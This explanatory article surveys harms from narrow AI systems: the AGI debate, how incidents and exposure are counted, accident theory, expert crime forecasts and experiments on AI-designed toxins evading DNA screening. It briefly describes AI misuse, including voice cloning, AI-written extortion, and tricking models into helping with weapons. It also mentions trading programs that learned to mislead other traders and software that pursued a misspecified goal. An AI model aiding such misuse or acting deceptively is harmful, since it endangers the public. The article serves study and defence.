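# Harms from narrow AI systems before the arrival of general intelligence

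## What narrow AI is, and three ways it does harm

Narrow artificial intelligence is software built and used for one kind of task, however well it performs that task. Face unlock on a phone, for example, only compares the face in front of the camera with a stored one. Other narrow systems drive cars, read medical scans, score loan applications, clone voices, design molecules and choose targets for weapons. Such a system can do damage without any understanding of the world beyond its task, so software with no concept of a pedestrian can still steer a car into one.

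General-purpose AI is a model that people can use for many different tasks. ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter or find an error in a spreadsheet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do. It could run payroll one month and learn contract law the next, as a capable new hire might. People disagree about whether anyone has built it.

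A narrow AI system can still be highly skilled. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser treats breadth and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate. Training a system on a single task doesn't necessarily make it narrow either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, points out that a language model also learns a single task, predicting the next word. Mastering that task takes so much knowledge of the world that people can then ask the model for almost anything. For the purpose of tracing harm, a system is narrow mostly because of the job its owner gives it.

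### Whether general intelligence has arrived

As of December 2026, there is no agreed date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some people think it has already arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The claim reached many more people on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". When asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's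 AGI Eras Tour*, took that reply to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also called it one.

The scores behind the claim are high. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the surrounding software carried its reasoning over from one request to the next. It scored 97.6% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But the society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

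Whether a system counts as general intelligence depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI's charter speaks of autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes a scheme that ranked ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging AGI", meaning broad in range but below the median skilled human in most domains. It also lists definitions that use economic thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10%. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age she doubts that "smarter than humans" can be measured until someone specifies which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. Tools and memory matter in practice, since Astra's score on a single test varied by 37 points depending on the software around it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that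 an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

Both camps then had new mathematical results to argue over. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had found the proof working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

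Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI. Alpöge had guided the work over months, and the method relied on a proof checker and a huge mathematical library that have no counterpart in a field like medicine. The episode reminded Marcus of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but did not generalise to much else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes an opposing view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to carry over to anything one can definitely test, including the making of better AI. Both Marcus and Yudkowsky tie the success to checkable answers, but they disagree about how wide a range of problems has them.

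The dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived matters less for narrow AI than one might expect. Hospitals would keep using scan-reading software, and taxi firms driverless cars, even if a chatbot maker announced that it had built AGI. "Before" general intelligence is therefore best read as "without needing" it. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes a similar distinction between loss of control of AI, which may depend on AGI, and many serious risks that do not. How much weight those risks deserve is a separate question.

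The harms covered here come from AI systems deployed for one task: driving, recognition, scoring, image and voice generation, molecule design or targeting. General-purpose models are included only for contrast or where the data do not separate them from narrow systems, which is often the case. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a standard form for reporting AI incidents (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Only seven of its 29 items are compulsory. The system's name and task are both optional, so a valid report may not show whether the system was narrow unless the free-text description mentions them. Researchers also sometimes have to group different kinds of systems together. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines self-harm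 and "conversational AI systems", a category that includes ChatGPT, the companion app Replika and the voice assistant Siri.

### Crime, accident and machines acting on their own

In a crime, someone intends harm, and AI is either the tool or the target. AI is the tool when a swindler copies a young woman's voice from a video she has posted, calls her father, and uses it to beg for £3,000 to get out of a foreign jail. It is the target when a loan applicant works out how a bank's scoring program weighs its inputs and forges payslips that will score well.

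Accidents and errors can cause harm that nobody intends. For example, a hospital might replace its X-ray machine with one that produces slightly darker images than those engineers used to train its scan-reading software. The software then marks a tumour as healthy tissue, and the radiologist, who has come to trust it, signs the report.

A narrow AI system can also do harm by acting on its own in the physical world. Suppose an army launches a drone that searches a valley and attacks whatever matches its stored pattern of an armoured vehicle. If the drone mistakes a farmer's tractor for one, it attacks before anyone can call it off.

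These categories overlap because they sort events by different criteria. Crime and accident differ in intent, while whether a machine acted on its own depends on how much control a person still had once it had started. The OECD form keeps the two separate. In one item, reporters can tick several options for how the system was linked to the incident, such as direct cause, human error, and "overreliance and intentional misuse". Another item grades autonomy in four steps, from software that only supports a human decision to software that acts with the human "out of the loop".

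Suppose an attacker paints false lane markings on a bend, and a driverless car follows them into a wall. The police would treat this as a crime with AI as the target. The manufacturer's engineers would treat it as an error, because a sober human driver would have ignored the paint. The crash also involved a car that was driving itself. It could appear in crime figures, vehicle crash reports and a database of AI incidents, and anyone who added the three totals would count it three times. But if the paint washed off before investigators arrived and they blamed the rain, it could also go unrecorded as an attack on AI in all three.

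### Incidents, exposure and the rate of harm

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. "Use or malfunction" covers both the swindler's phone call and the missed tumour. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

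In a hypothetical city, small robots deliver parcels along the pavements, and their cameras work badly at dusk. This defect is a hazard from the first day of service, whether or not anything happens. One evening a robot rolls straight at a toddler, and a parent pulls the child away. This is a near miss, an event that would have caused harm had circumstances been slightly different. A week later a robot knocks a man down and breaks his wrist, which is an incident.

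The OECD wording puts the near miss and the weak cameras under the same heading because both could plausibly lead to harm. The two are worth distinguishing because a near miss is a failure that has already occurred, and the operator can learn from it before anybody is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses near-miss reporting as a separate design question.

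In the first year the robots cover 1 million kilometres, and the city records 50 injuries. In the second year they cover 3 million kilometres, and the city records 100. A newspaper can truthfully print that injuries have doubled. But exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as "the opportunity for harm to occur", has tripled. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure:

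- Year 1: 50 ÷ 1 million km = 50 injuries per million km
- Year 2: 100 ÷ 3 million km = about 33 injuries per million km

Reports have doubled, use has tripled, and the rate has fallen by a third. The rising count still matters because the hospital has twice as many patients to treat. But the falling rate changes what the city should look for, since it suggests that the robots have become somewhat safer and that reports have risen because there are far more of them. The same pattern occurs in real data. Mengesha and colleagues, who have published a method for separating harm from exposure, estimate that harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm rose about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025 while exposure roughly tripled.

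All this assumes that the city hears about every injury, which it will not. Under-reporting is the gap between the harm that occurs and the harm that somebody records, and it adds a third factor to the count:

recorded injuries = exposure × harm rate × share recorded

Suppose people report half of all injuries in the first year. By the second year the novelty has worn off, fewer people ring the council, and the share drops to a third.

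| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres travelled | 1 million | 3 million | tripled |
| Injuries recorded | 50 | 100 | doubled |
| Recorded rate per million km | 50 | 33 | down by a third |
| Share of injuries recorded | one half | one third | down by a third |
| Injuries that occurred | 100 | 300 | tripled |
| True rate per million km | 100 | 100 | none |

The robots are exactly as dangerous as they were, and the recorded rate fell only because people reported a smaller share of injuries. If that share had stayed at one half, the true rate would have fallen from 100 to about 67, the same one-third drop as in the recorded rate. Under-reporting always hides victims, but it distorts the trend only when the share reported changes. Such a change can create a false trend or hide a real one. The share can rise as easily as it can fall, for instance when a death in the news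 prompts people to report bruises they would otherwise have forgotten.

The choice of exposure measure can also mislead. If the robots did most of their second-year driving at night on empty pavements, kilometres would overstate the opportunity for harm, and a count of the pedestrians they passed would be better, if anyone had kept one. Robot operators can at least get the distance from a log. There is no similar record of attempted crimes because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. If a swindler tries a cloned voice on 1,000 fathers and fools three of them, there will be at most three reports and no record of the other 997 calls.

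## Theory and expert forecasts of harm from limited systems

People were writing about the dangers of narrow AI before there were many incidents. Some reasoned from theories of how machines and organisations fail, and others asked groups of experts what criminals would do next. Neither method can establish how often harm occurs, but both produced claims specific enough to dispute, and some of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

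### A different catastrophe at each level of power

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger argued that debate about AI concentrated on mild problems such as unemployment and on extinction caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They thought this left out most of the possible risks. They sorted possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose decision or mistake triggers them, and concluded that each level of power has its own typical catastrophes.

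A narrow AI system cannot plan to take over the world, as a superintelligence might, but it can be superhuman in its one domain. If that domain is finding security holes in software, the people who run it can do enormous damage. Because narrow AI depends on its users to do this harm, Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that methods for controlling a superintelligence would be much use against it. They would instead watch the programmers, terrorists and company owners.

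By catastrophe they mean human extinction or the end of civilisation, so they leave out crashes of self-driving cars. They divide narrow AI into the systems of 2018 and what they call robotic brains: home robots, military drones and the like with some command of language, which they thought could appear as early as 2024. These are their examples for the two levels:

| Cause | Narrow AI of 2018 | Robotic brains |
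|---|---|---|
| Human error | Accident in critical infrastructure | Wrong command to a robotic army |
| Human terror | AI in dangerous biotechnology | Swarms of "slaughterbots", small drones that recognise and kill people |
| People knowingly taking a risk | Decisive strategic advantage for whoever owns the AI | Early adoption of untested AI |
| Errors and bugs in the AI | – | Ransomware that improves itself |
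| Many parties interacting | Mass unemployment | An economy that no longer needs people |
| AI as a mere tool | Help with other weapons of mass destruction | A super-addictive drug |
| Lack of a stronger AI | – | Other catastrophic risks go uncontrolled |

Turchin and Denkenberger describe malicious software in the most detail. An ordinary computer virus exploits flaws its author already knew about. A virus with some narrow AI could search for new flaws, adapt to different kinds of hardware, and read a victim's email to write to their friends in a familiar style. None of this requires general intelligence. The harm depends on what the infected machines can do. Infecting a few nuclear weapon control systems would be enough for a catastrophe, while less powerful machines would have to be infected all over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine hacked autopilots flying airliners into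 nuclear power stations, and a lone biologist who uses narrow AI to work out the most dangerous viral genomes and starts several pandemics at once.

They themselves think a virus that reached only one of these domains would not cause extinction, and that killer drones are more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe alone. If such viruses appear gradually, antivirus companies can prepare and people can switch off the most vulnerable systems. For the catastrophe to happen, the viruses would therefore have to appear suddenly, and would probably have to be built for maximum damage and reach almost every computerised system. They leave the probabilities to future work. The classification is useful for noticing neglected cases, but it gives little reason to expect any particular one.

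### How small faults become large accidents

Infrastructure can fail without being attacked. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies to AI a theory from *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of why complex technologies fail. The theory concerns systems that are both tightly coupled and complexly interactive. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the others, with little slack for anyone to stop it. In a complexly interactive system, the parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot follow. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, so he called such accidents normal.

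Suppose a supermarket chain with in-store pharmacies uses one program to order stock and another to schedule its lorries. One Monday, a fault makes the tills count every carton of milk twice. The ordering program treats the extra sales as a surge in demand and orders more milk. There are too few lorries to carry it, so the scheduling program takes some off the pharmacy round. By Tuesday, several shops have run out of insulin, and the pharmacy staff have no reason to suspect the tills. Both programs have worked as their makers intended. The insulin would still have arrived if a manager had approved large orders by hand, or if milk and medicine had travelled on separate lorries.

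Whether a person can step in before a fault becomes an accident depends, according to Williams and Yampolskiy, on four things:

- how long the AI's output takes to have an effect
- how much of the system's state the operators can see
- how often and how closely they look
- whether they can correct the problem once they have found it

Automated share trading does badly on the first, because a market can go from apparent normality to disaster before anyone notices a problem. Good performance can also weaken the third and fourth, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails and get out of practice at doing its job themselves.

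The main reply to Perrow is high reliability theory, which starts from the fact that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations train constantly, keep backups, and let the people on the spot make decisions while everyone shares the same safety goals. Williams and Yampolskiy adopt a reconciliation of the two theories based on how organisations change over time. A good safety record makes people complacent, and staff gradually depart from written procedure because the shortcuts work. When an emergency then demands close coordination, they can no longer manage it. Inevitability also matters less when a system has a limited life, since an accident that is certain to happen eventually may still be unlikely during the 30 years that anybody will use the machine.

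Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures. They found some malicious intent in eight and inferred that most AI incidents are accidental. The count is weak evidence for this, because a database of failures may omit crimes in which the AI worked as the criminal intended, such as using a cloned voice to defraud a bank.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a more practical approach. It distinguishes three types of failure and illustrates each with invented stories, most of them based on real incidents.

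A failure of robustness occurs when an unfamiliar input makes the system malfunction. In one story, a company trains its driverless taxis to brake for human faces. When city buses start carrying posters of Bruce Springsteen, the taxis stop short beside them, causing thousands of collisions. A failure of specification occurs when the system pursues something slightly different from what its owner wanted. In another story, a power company's software earns huge profits in a heatwave by rapidly switching its turbines up and down, but it doesn't account for wear and tear, and dozens of turbines break. A failure of assurance occurs when people cannot properly monitor or control the system. In a third story, dispatch software sends ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the software's odd decisions have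 always turned out well before.

Arnold and Toner expect severe accidents to be more likely where there is competitive pressure, where the system is complex or too fast for human intervention, where users are untrained or distracted, and where many copies of one system are in use. Complexity and speed are close to Perrow's two properties. The point about copies adds to his theory. If the vision software in a fleet of taxis misjudges cyclists at dusk, the fleet is a danger in every city it serves on the same evening, whereas a human driver with the same flaw is a danger on only one road at a time.

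In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) re-examine disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand, but their organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They also stress that an accident can happen when every component works to specification, so a high score on a standard accuracy measure such as AUC does not make a system safe. One of their AI examples is software that selected patients for extra medical care, using past spending as a measure of illness. It underestimated the needs of Black patients in the United States, who spend less on care than equally ill white patients. This case fits the argument about known hazards less well than Challenger does, because the developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced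 it.

The disagreement matters for prevention. A register of near misses will prevent few accidents if they arise from combinations of events that nobody could have foreseen. It might prevent many if someone usually knew of the danger beforehand, provided that the people who read the register have the power to stop the machine. The two accounts are partly compatible, because engineers can know that a seal is weak without knowing when it will fail.

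### Catastrophe, ordinary hazard or warning

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, rate failures of narrow AI as "moderate", on the same level as failures of computer security. A bank robbed by hackers can repair its systems and carry on, so keeping the number of successful attacks low is enough. A superintelligence might leave no chance of recovery after a single failure, so the only acceptable number of failures is zero.

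Under this argument, the test is whether people can recover from a failure, and that depends at least as much on what a system controls as on how intelligent it is. The paper's own list of AI failures includes chatbots that turned abusive, a game-playing program that lost a game, and the Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the same false alarm as a case in which only quick intervention by the officer Stanislav Petrov prevented nuclear war. A very limited system therefore nearly caused harm from which recovery might have been impossible.

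In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI as "normal technology", like electricity. They say people adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 examples of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. They also argue that markets and regulators punish carelessness, citing Cruise, a robotaxi company that expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results. Cruise lost its licence, fell behind and was set to close in 2025.

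Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against deliberate misuse should act after the AI has produced its output. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browsers that block malicious websites and trained employees can all stop the fraud, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, they propose screening purchases of materials. If they are right, preventing most harm from narrow AI requires more of the work that safety inspectors and security departments already do.

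Their case has gaps, some of which they acknowledge. They leave out military AI, so they don't address drone swarms or false nuclear alarms. They admit that market discipline works poorly where it is hard to trace harm to a product, as with the programs that choose what people see on social media. They also grant that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, which is an extreme case of the danger of many copies. Slow adoption is reassuring only when the adopter is cautious, and scammers can use voice-cloning software without first satisfying a regulator, as a hospital must before using a new diagnostic program.

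A technology that is "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense can still cause a catastrophe, as the chemical plant at Bhopal did. They would agree, since they recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risk. They disagree with Turchin and Denkenberger mainly about whether defences will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor are more likely to be right if attacks develop gradually than if a well-prepared attack comes as a surprise.

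A third view is that harm from limited systems matters mainly as a warning. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, alongside their "moderate" rating, call today's failures "just a warning" of what general AI could do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that what it calls warning shots provide tangible evidence that something is wrong, and that early ones are better than late ones because they are easier to contain and leave more time to respond. It also cautions against relying on them, because more attention does not guarantee a solution if the problem is hard, and warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not the systems have become safer.

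In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss whether an AI disaster would serve as a warning. They believe that nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence, so any disaster people can learn from will involve a much weaker AI, and people may well learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies could say that it was too stupid to notice and that the next one should be cleverer.

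In the two authors' view, what people learn from a shock depends on who has a plan ready when it comes, and history gives this some support. They point out that COVID-19 killed millions of people and experts could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet research on making viruses more dangerous continued in much of the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to.

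A narrow system's failure is more useful as a warning about similar systems than about very different ones. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is concerned with AI agents that plan strategically and might seek power, and a program that overlooks a tumour provides little evidence about them. But a hospital can learn a great deal from the error about other scan-reading programs, especially if an engineer can trace it to darker images from a new X-ray machine. Yudkowsky and Soares praise this kind of learning in space flight, where NASA's engineers traced the probable causes of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 and built a safer spacecraft. The two writers deny that anyone can do the same for the inner workings of today's large AI models. Their objection also applies to narrow systems, to the extent that those systems resemble the large models inside. The harm to the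 patient matters even if the case teaches nothing about superintelligence.

### What experts expected criminals to do

Forecasts of crime are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, because some of the predicted crimes should have happened by now. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 people, came out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. It covers only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, so they reasoned from the technology's properties. Software is easy to copy, can outperform people at some tasks, spreads quickly and lets an attacker stay far from the victim.

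"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. Its best example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for one particular person. If a swindler can write ten such messages a day and one in ten succeeds, he gets one victim a day, the same as if he sent 10,000 identical messages and one in 10,000 succeeded. Software that could write 10,000 personal messages a day with the same one-in-ten success rate would produce 1,000 victims a day, removing the protection that the labour of writing had given most people without their knowing it.

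Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into digital, physical and political security and illustrated them with short scenarios. In one, the administrator of a security robot opens an infected brochure about model trains, which an AI system chose as bait after studying her online profile. In another, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside joins the robots that clean a ministry, works alongside them for a while, and then drives up to the finance minister and explodes. The first attack would no longer surprise a security department, but the second has no well-known real counterpart. No course of events could have proved the scenarios wrong, however, because Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities and said that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts.

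King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) reviewed the academic literature for *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, searching five databases in October 2017. A general search for AI and crime found mostly papers about catching criminals, so they went through the areas of crime in *Archbold*, the standard handbook for British criminal lawyers, one by one. They included only acts that were plausible with existing technology, required AI as an essential factor and were already crimes under domestic law, which excluded war crimes.

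The review found results in five areas: financial markets, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and a combined category of theft, fraud, forgery and impersonation. It found nothing significant in nine others, including money laundering, firearms and motor vehicle offences. Even in the five areas, the literature was thin. Excluding Google Scholar, from which the reviewers always took the first 50 results, the databases returned six papers on theft, fraud and forgery. The review is a much better guide to what researchers had thought about by 2017 than to what criminals were doing, so the empty search on money laundering does not show that money launderers had no use for AI.

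Four problems recur across the five areas. Software may develop behaviour its designers never intended, as when trading programs in a simulated market learned to mislead other traders with fake orders. Guilt becomes hard to assign, because criminal law usually requires both an act and a guilty mind, and a machine may perform the act without any human knowing that it would. Monitoring is difficult when programs act quickly and across several platforms. Finally, a program that people trust can manipulate them. King and colleagues identified the weaker claims, and called the fear that sex robots would encourage sexual offences speculative.

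### The UCL ranking

The most systematic forecast came from University College London (UCL), which held a two-day workshop in February 2019. The 31 participants included 14 academics, ten people from defence, police and government, and seven from private companies. They looked up to 15 years ahead, and the results appeared in 2020 as *AI-enabled future crime*. Working in small groups, they rated each crime on four scales:

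- Harm: the damage to victims or to society.
- Criminal profit: how far the criminal would achieve the aim, whether that was money, terror or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability: how feasible the crime was, given the technology and data it required.
- Defeatability: how hard the crime would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high rating meant that it was difficult to defeat.

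For every scale, each group had a grid of 16 squares, arranged in columns of one, two, three, four, three, two and one. The participants wrote the crimes on sticky notes and moved them about until the least worrying were on the left and the most worrying on the right. This spared them from arguing over the exact order of the crimes in the middle. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across the groups, and rescaled them so that each scale had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then combined the four numbers:

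score = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum stands for the chance that a criminal will succeed, and the second for how bad success would be. Here is the calculation for two crimes with invented values:

| | Phone call in a cloned voice | Takeover of a city's traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Achievability | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Difficulty of defeat | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| First sum | 1.3 | −0.6 |
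| Harm | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Profit | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Second sum | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Score (the smaller sum) | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Adding up all four values would have ranked the traffic lights above the phone call, by 2.9 to 2.2. Taking the smaller sum puts the phone call first, because a crime must be both likely to succeed and damaging to rank high. But the formula allows trade-offs within each sum. A crime that is very easy to attempt and fairly easy to block can get the same score as one that is hard to attempt and almost impossible to block. The scores are also purely relative. Zero means average for this list, and participants using the grid would have had to name a most worrying crime even if all of them had been trivial.

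The paper describes 20 crimes, although it gives the number as 18, and rates six of them as high concern and the rest as medium or low. By late 2026, those six had materialized to very different degrees.

**Audio and video impersonation** was the top concern, with high ratings on all four scales. Participants rated profit lowest of the four because they expected individuals to be easier victims than institutions. Impersonation has since fooled a large company as well. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

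The use of driverless vehicles as weapons still seems to be only a forecast, as no attack of this kind has been widely reported. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 with a rented pickup truck drove it himself. Robotaxis are awkward to use as weapons because the companies that own them monitor their fleets. They have been easier to attack, and during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025 people set fire to several Waymo cars.

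Tailored phishing is now routine, although its extent is hard to measure because no one can reliably tell from an email who or what wrote it. The forecast of this crime was correct, but it is weak evidence about narrow AI because criminals can use a general-purpose chatbot.

**Disrupting AI-controlled systems** could cause blackouts and food supply failures, the participants thought, but they rated it low on achievability because they believed an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the system. Actual disruptions have mostly been less serious. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

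**Large-scale blackmail** has occurred in part. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photographs into sexual images and demanding money from the people in them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write ransom demands tailored to each. The Claude case is close to what the participants described, except that the victims were organisations and the tool was again a general-purpose model.

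**AI-authored fake news** is abundant. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had identified more than 1,200 websites that published AI-generated news with little or no human oversight. Fake news received its high harm rating because it could influence events such as elections, but that influence is much harder to demonstrate than the existence of the websites.

The workshop's predictions have so far been more accurate for crimes that need only a computer than for those that require control of physical machinery, though the forecasts run until 2034. Participants clearly underestimated at least one of the crimes they ranked lower. They rated cyberattacks that learn and adapt as only a medium concern, partly because they were unsure that criminals could carry them out, but attacks with AI agents increased quickly in 2026.

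The UCL exercise had no separate category for sexual deepfakes of private individuals, although King and colleagues had already described pornographic face-swap videos as a new means of harassment. Participants tended to give low ratings to crimes against single victims, such as stalking, because they saw little scope for committing them on a large scale. Within a few years, "nudify" apps that needed only one photograph and a few seconds had made sexual deepfakes possible on a large scale, and schoolchildren were using the apps on photographs of their classmates.

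## Laboratory experiments on what narrow AI makes possible

Participants in the UCL workshop judged how achievable each crime was. Experimenters can measure part of this by building the attack, or a harmless version of it, and counting how often it works. They have done so with toxic molecules and proteins, cloned voices and faces, altered road signs, and programs that set prices. The success rates hold only under the conditions of each test, which differ from those most criminals work under.

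### Toxic molecules and redesigned proteins

According to Transformer, a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon without AGI, using only a model with powerful biological capabilities. Experiments have tested whether narrow AI can design dangerous substances, but they have tested much less of the later work needed to make a weapon.

The best-known chemical test began when a Swiss arms control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, to speak about misuse of AI in drug discovery. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had software that proposed medicines and avoided toxic molecules. For the talk, they set it to seek toxic molecules instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules it rated as highly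 toxic. They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more poisonous.

Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, so they remain one program's predictions. The experiment did not establish how many would be poisonous, stable or possible to manufacture. The list included a known nerve agent, which is some evidence that the predictions were sound, but it also supports the critics' argument that new agents add little to existing ones. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" when the world already has enough ordinary ones. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, used sarin, which chemists had discovered in the 1930s. Someone who cannot make a known agent gains little from a list of unknown ones, though a government with good chemists might gain more.

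Urbina and colleagues recommended ethics training for science students, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and access to models through an interface the developer controls. They also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Training and hotlines depend on honest people noticing a problem. Controlled access could obstruct someone intent on misuse, but only until somebody else builds and releases a similar model.

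Biology has a more convenient place for a check, which is the ordering of DNA. Making a protein designed on a computer requires DNA that encodes it, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies that use software to compare each order with sequences known to be dangerous. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern and tested whether the screening tools would detect them. Thousands of variants got through. The team then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

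All of this work was done on computers. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing a working toxin from an AI-generated sequence takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that many of the variants might be impractical to make. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), including several members of the original team, tested safe stand-in proteins in a laboratory. They found in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still not work. The software could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped screening.

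The first experiment therefore found a real gap in the screening, but far fewer usable toxins could have passed through it than the number of variants suggests. The second point may not hold for newer design models. The revised abstract of *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* limits the finding to models in common use in early 2024, and such models have had more than two years to improve.

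Defences have also improved. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) retested four patched tools on short fragments of redesigned sequences. Two robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. Horvitz still calls for new methods that do not depend on comparing sequences. One candidate is watermarking AI-generated proteins, though this would identify only proteins from software that adds a watermark. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that adds a watermark without degrading the protein's function.

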